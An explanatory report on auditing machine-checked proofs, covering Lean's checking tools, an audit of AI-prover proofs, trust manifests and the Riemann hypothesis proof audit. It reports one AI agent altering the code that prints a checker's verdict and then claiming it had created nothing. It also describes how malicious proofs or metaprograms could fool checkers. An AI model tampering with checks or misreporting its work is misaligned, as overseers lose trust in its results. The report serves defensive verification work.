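### The steps in order

1. Fix the statement before anyone sees the proof. The customer or auditor writes down the specification with all its definitions and keeps a copy that the producer cannot change. This catches edited contracts and misleading definitions, but not a statement that was wrong from the start.

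2. Rebuild everything from clean sources, on a machine the producer doesn't control and with official copies of the libraries. This catches missing files and doctored compiled ones. A faulty build script will misreport again, though, as IronFleet's did when the prover crashed. The auditor should therefore also submit a false claim and confirm that the build fails.

3. List the axioms and bypasses. This exposes claims that the producer assumed instead of proving. The list doesn't show whether an axiom is true, and it will look normal if a proof exploits a bug in the checker.

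4. Export the proof and recheck it outside the producer's process. With an SMT solver, the auditor checks the certificate against the original query. Code that tampered with the checker during the build has no influence here, but a bug in the checker itself still does.

5. Run a second checker. It catches a bug that only one of the two has. It doesn't help against a shared bug, or against a proof that exploits a different bug in each, as the Collatz "disproof" did.

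6. Test the specification with examples, mutants and a search for a second permitted output. This finds many weak or infeasible specifications. An error in a case that nobody tested will remain.

7. Inspect the unverified boundaries. The auditor lists the code that no theorem covers, such as parsers, wrappers and the runtime, and fuzzes it. This would have found both bugs in lean-zip. It can miss faults that appear only on other platforms or after very rare events.

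8. Record the versions, settings and file hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes). The record catches no error by itself. It lets others repeat the audit, and when someone later discloses a bug in Lean 4.32.1, users can tell whether they need to check the proof again.

A computer can do most of the work in steps 2 to 5. The other steps need judgement, and the bugs found in verified systems suggest that these steps deserve more of the auditor's time. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in three verified distributed systems, 13 were in the specifications or the interfaces to unverified code.

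### How Lean recommends checking a proof

Lean's official guidance describes four checks, each of which protects against more than the one before.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof that follows from this file and its imports | The authors of the imported libraries, including that they left no gaps and added no unsound axioms |
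| Axiom listing | Neither the theorem nor anything it depends on uses `sorry` or an unexpected axiom | The honesty of those authors |
| lean4checker | The kernel accepts the proofs when it reads them again from the compiled files | That no author is "very cunningly malicious" |
| comparator | The proof establishes exactly the statement in a file that the user wrote | The statement, the sandbox, comparator itself and the checkers |

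The marks in the editor can mislead because they appear even if a theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is incomplete. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. For `swap`, the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p", it lists none. Most mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof of the theorem or of one it relies on is incomplete.

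The axiom list also shows whether a proof uses native evaluation, which runs compiled code. Up to Lean 4.28, all such calculations shared one axiom about the compiler. Since version 4.29, `native_decide` adds a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can count the results that rest on compiled code. External checkers cannot confirm those results because they don't have Lean's compiler.

In Lean, a metaprogram can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by replaying the stored proofs, but it relies on the compiled files having a valid structure, and an attacker could craft a file that doesn't have one. Building a library also runs its code. The Lean Language Reference warns that if that code takes over the machine, "no further meaningful checks are possible."

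Comparator checks a submitted proof against a theorem statement, called the challenge, that the user writes in a trusted environment. It builds the proof in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the data through Lean's kernel, an external checker or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the challenge. The guidance reserves this for high-risk cases such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI". The result still depends on five assumptions: Lean's logic is sound, Comparator works correctly, the sandbox holds, no bug affects all the checkers at once, and the challenge means what the user thinks it means.

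The last of these is the hardest to meet. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that a Lean certificate can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI system produced it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof may add axioms or use malicious metaprogramming, which the checks above can detect. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality, in which case comparator would compare the proof with a faulty challenge. Tao considers this a particular risk when AI also wrote the statement.

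### An audit of published proofs

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 proofs that the developers of AI provers had released to support their published scores. The proofs were for problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote 438 of them and Kimina-Prover-72B wrote 197. The team checked each proof with the exact version of Mathlib that its prover had used.

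All 635 proofs passed when the team accepted compiled evaluation, and none contained `sorry` or an unexpected axiom. When the team applied a stricter rule and trusted only the kernel, all the DeepSeek proofs passed, but 11 of the 197 Kimina proofs failed because they used `native_decide`, although the statements they were meant to prove may still be true.

The audit also estimated how often the formal statement differs from the problem as stated in words. It flagged 15.2% of the items for DeepSeek's proofs of the miniF2F test problems, but this figure does not cover all 635 proofs. The provers receive these statements from the benchmark, so a mismatch is usually an error in the benchmark.

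That measure is much less reliable than the axiom check. It uses SBERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can estimate how similar they are. Changing "less than" to "at most" barely affects the similarity score, but it can change a theorem completely. The evidence for the measure is that its rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found by hand in another project, ReForm. But the rates can agree even if the flagged statements differ. If experts found 14 faulty statements among 100 and the score flagged 15 different ones, the rates would be one point apart even though the score had missed every error. The 15.2% is therefore a reason to read the flagged statements, but it doesn't measure how many statements are faulty.

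Yang and colleagues could not audit a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2. They found that its "released proofs" for miniF2F were only the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. The system may still have solved the problems, but outsiders cannot confirm its score from those files.

### Trust manifests and repeated checks

An audit ends with a list of remaining assumptions. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, where AI agents built verified checkers for solver certificates, Philipp makes this list part of the result. Each component has a trust manifest that lists every bypass, every trusted parser, the code that prints the verdict, and every tool with unchecked output. Each entry needs a justification. A program compares the bypasses in the code with those in the manifest and fails if they differ.

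A manifest would have helped with the linked list that Claude verified in Verus, where the output "45 verified, 0 errors" did not show that 11 assumptions remained. A manifest resembles the attestations that software suppliers issue to document how they built a product. Unlike those attestations, Philipp's manifests do not yet carry an outside party's signature or refer to one particular executable.

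The project also ignores what an agent reports about its own work. Before new work is integrated, a separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean state, compares the resulting programs bit for bit with the producer's, reruns the tests, and often writes a new counterexample. Even these checks can check nothing, as when the agent that integrates the work discovered that one of its own comparisons had compared no files because the file names were wrong.

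To find such gaps, Philipp had the agents insert known defects and see which checks stopped them.

| Type of defect | Inserted | Not stopped at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate for a satisfiable formula | 5 | 0 |
| Fault in the step from program to solver query | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden bypass | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

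The checkers and the translation validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them. The 14 defects that got through were aimed at the ordinary scripts and rules around those tools. Some of the scripts looked for a bypass in the wrong form or protected a file against only some ways of changing it. Other checks were missing. For example, the agents had been running the translation validator because their instructions told them to, but nothing forced them to run it.

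The most serious gap was in the code that prints the verdict, which lies outside the proof. If someone changes that code, a verified checker can reject a false certificate and still print "verified". The manifest had listed the code as trusted but did not specify its contents. It now records a hash of every file that contains trusted code.

After the repairs, the checks stopped every defect in the catalogue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents used that catalogue when writing the repairs, and it contains only attacks that somebody had already thought of. Philipp first tried to use AI agents as free-roaming attackers, but their safety guardrails blocked or halted the attempt. Before the halt, one agent changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. The protections also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent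 that tried to disable them might succeed.

No automatic check can stop a backdoor that the specification permits. The certificate checker's specification requires only that the checker never accept a refutation of a satisfiable formula. A version that rejects valid certificates on a secret signal, or copies its input elsewhere, would still meet that specification. A person has to read the specification to find such omissions.

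### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. He published a four-page note and, in place of a paper, about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he thinks a printed version would be far too long for any human to check.

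Alpöge could not vouch for every part of the proof himself. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", so the case for the proof rested almost entirely on an audit.

The statement, at least, is short enough to read. Mathlib already contained it as a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`. The hypothesis is that any complex number s where the zeta function is 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only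 support it.

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Basis for the answer "yes" |
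|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Volunteers wrote a separate file with only the statement, and two tools matched it to the proved theorem |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

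*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, is the most detailed public record. Sutherland compiled all the modules within hours of the announcement. The axiom listing showed only the three standard axioms, so the proof does not rely on native evaluation. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function hidden in the library.

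He then ran several checkers on the proof. Lean's kernel accepted every module when a tool replayed the compiled files. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the full 61.6-gigabyte export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Lean4lean accepted all the modules, though five hit its step limit until he raised it.

The newest checker was con-leche, by Joachim Breitner. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Lean had no such checker during the summer's kernel bugs, and Breitner says they are why he started work on one in July. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. An older version, included with Lean 4.36.0, gave no verdict because it did not support one type used in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", which is not a rejection. Without version numbers in the log, a reader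 could easily have thought the two results contradicted each other.

At first it was unclear whether the official kernel had finished checking the exported file. When Sutherland updated his page on the evening of 20 November, that check and a full run of comparator were both still in progress. The joint statement of 21 November listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but according to a Russian-language report on iXBT, both runs were still in progress in the update of 22 November. Someone else in the community may have finished the kernel run sooner. This matters little for confidence in the result, since the same kernel had already accepted every module in compiled form and the independent checkers had accepted the export.

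Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model helped find the proof. An auditor would normally avoid such a connection, but Sutherland published the commands, the hashes and the exported files, and anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein replicated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

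The remaining doubts concern unlikely coincidences, such as a verified checker and several independent ones all accepting the same false step. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong is "approximately zero", which is a reasonable judgement. For comparison, twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and were "99% certain" it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014.

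A proof can be correct before people understand it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a machine check before it considers awarding its $1 million prize for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the solution must be published in a qualifying outlet and generally accepted by mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication.

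Most software is harder to audit than this proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be defined in a few lines, which experts had settled before Claude began, and no program has to run afterwards. Readers of the Signal proof, by contrast, must trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description written for that project, and then ask whether the model matches a real phone.

### What certification standards require

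For aircraft and security products, an authority that follows a written standard often decides whether to accept a proof. Under these standards, a proof is one piece of evidence among several.

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of products. The developer writes a security target, which lists the threats, the security requirements and the assumptions about the environment. An independent laboratory evaluates the product against it, and a national body issues the certificate for a particular version and configuration. Government agencies and other customers can also fix requirements before the developer starts by publishing a protection profile, which covers a whole class of products.

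The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The top two require a formal model of the security policy. EAL7 also requires formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. It doesn't require a proof about the source code or the compiled program. A proof like the one for Signal would therefore go further than EAL7 in that respect, but it would not replace the rest of the evaluation, which includes independent testing and a search for vulnerabilities.

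Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe recognise DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more verification activities, and someone other than the developer must carry out many of them.

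Its supplement DO-333 lets a company use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. The company must meet several conditions:

- The notation has a mathematically exact meaning, and the company can justify that the method is sound.
- The company states and justifies every assumption behind the analysis.
- A review shows that the formal version of each requirement is faithful to the original.
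- If the proof concerns source code, further evidence shows that the proved properties also hold for the compiled program.

Some tests on the real hardware are always necessary. Where proof replaces testing, the company can no longer measure which parts of the code its tests exercised. DO-333 then requires evidence that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended behaviour. This evidence addresses the kind of backdoor that a weak specification permits and a proof alone would miss.

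DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is fit for its purpose. A company must qualify a tool if the tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C determines which of the five qualification levels applies. For Level A software, a tool that generates code for the aircraft needs TQL-1, the strictest level. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company also uses its results to justify skipping other work.

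This rule suits the separation between finding a proof and checking it. If a qualified checker examines every proof, the language model that wrote the proofs shouldn't need qualification, and neither should an SMT solver whose certificates a qualified checker confirms. The company would have to qualify the version of the checker it uses, in the setting where it uses it, and review it again after an update. Lean's kernel received twelve changes in a single release in August 2026, so keeping up with frequent updates could take considerable work. A model that writes the program itself would need TQL-1 unless the company verifies the generated code as thoroughly as a human's. TQL-1 requires a development process about as strict as that for the aircraft software, which a general-purpose language model seems unlikely to meet.

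None of these standards contains a rule about proofs written by AI. The three aviation documents date from 2011, and the current edition of Common Criteria is from 2022. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning and the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety are mainly about learned components in aviation systems, which raise other problems. A regulator may have decided the question for a particular project, because companies agree their verification plans with regulators in advance, but they rarely publish those agreements. The explicit guidance on AI-written proofs comes from Lean's developers, who have no regulatory power.
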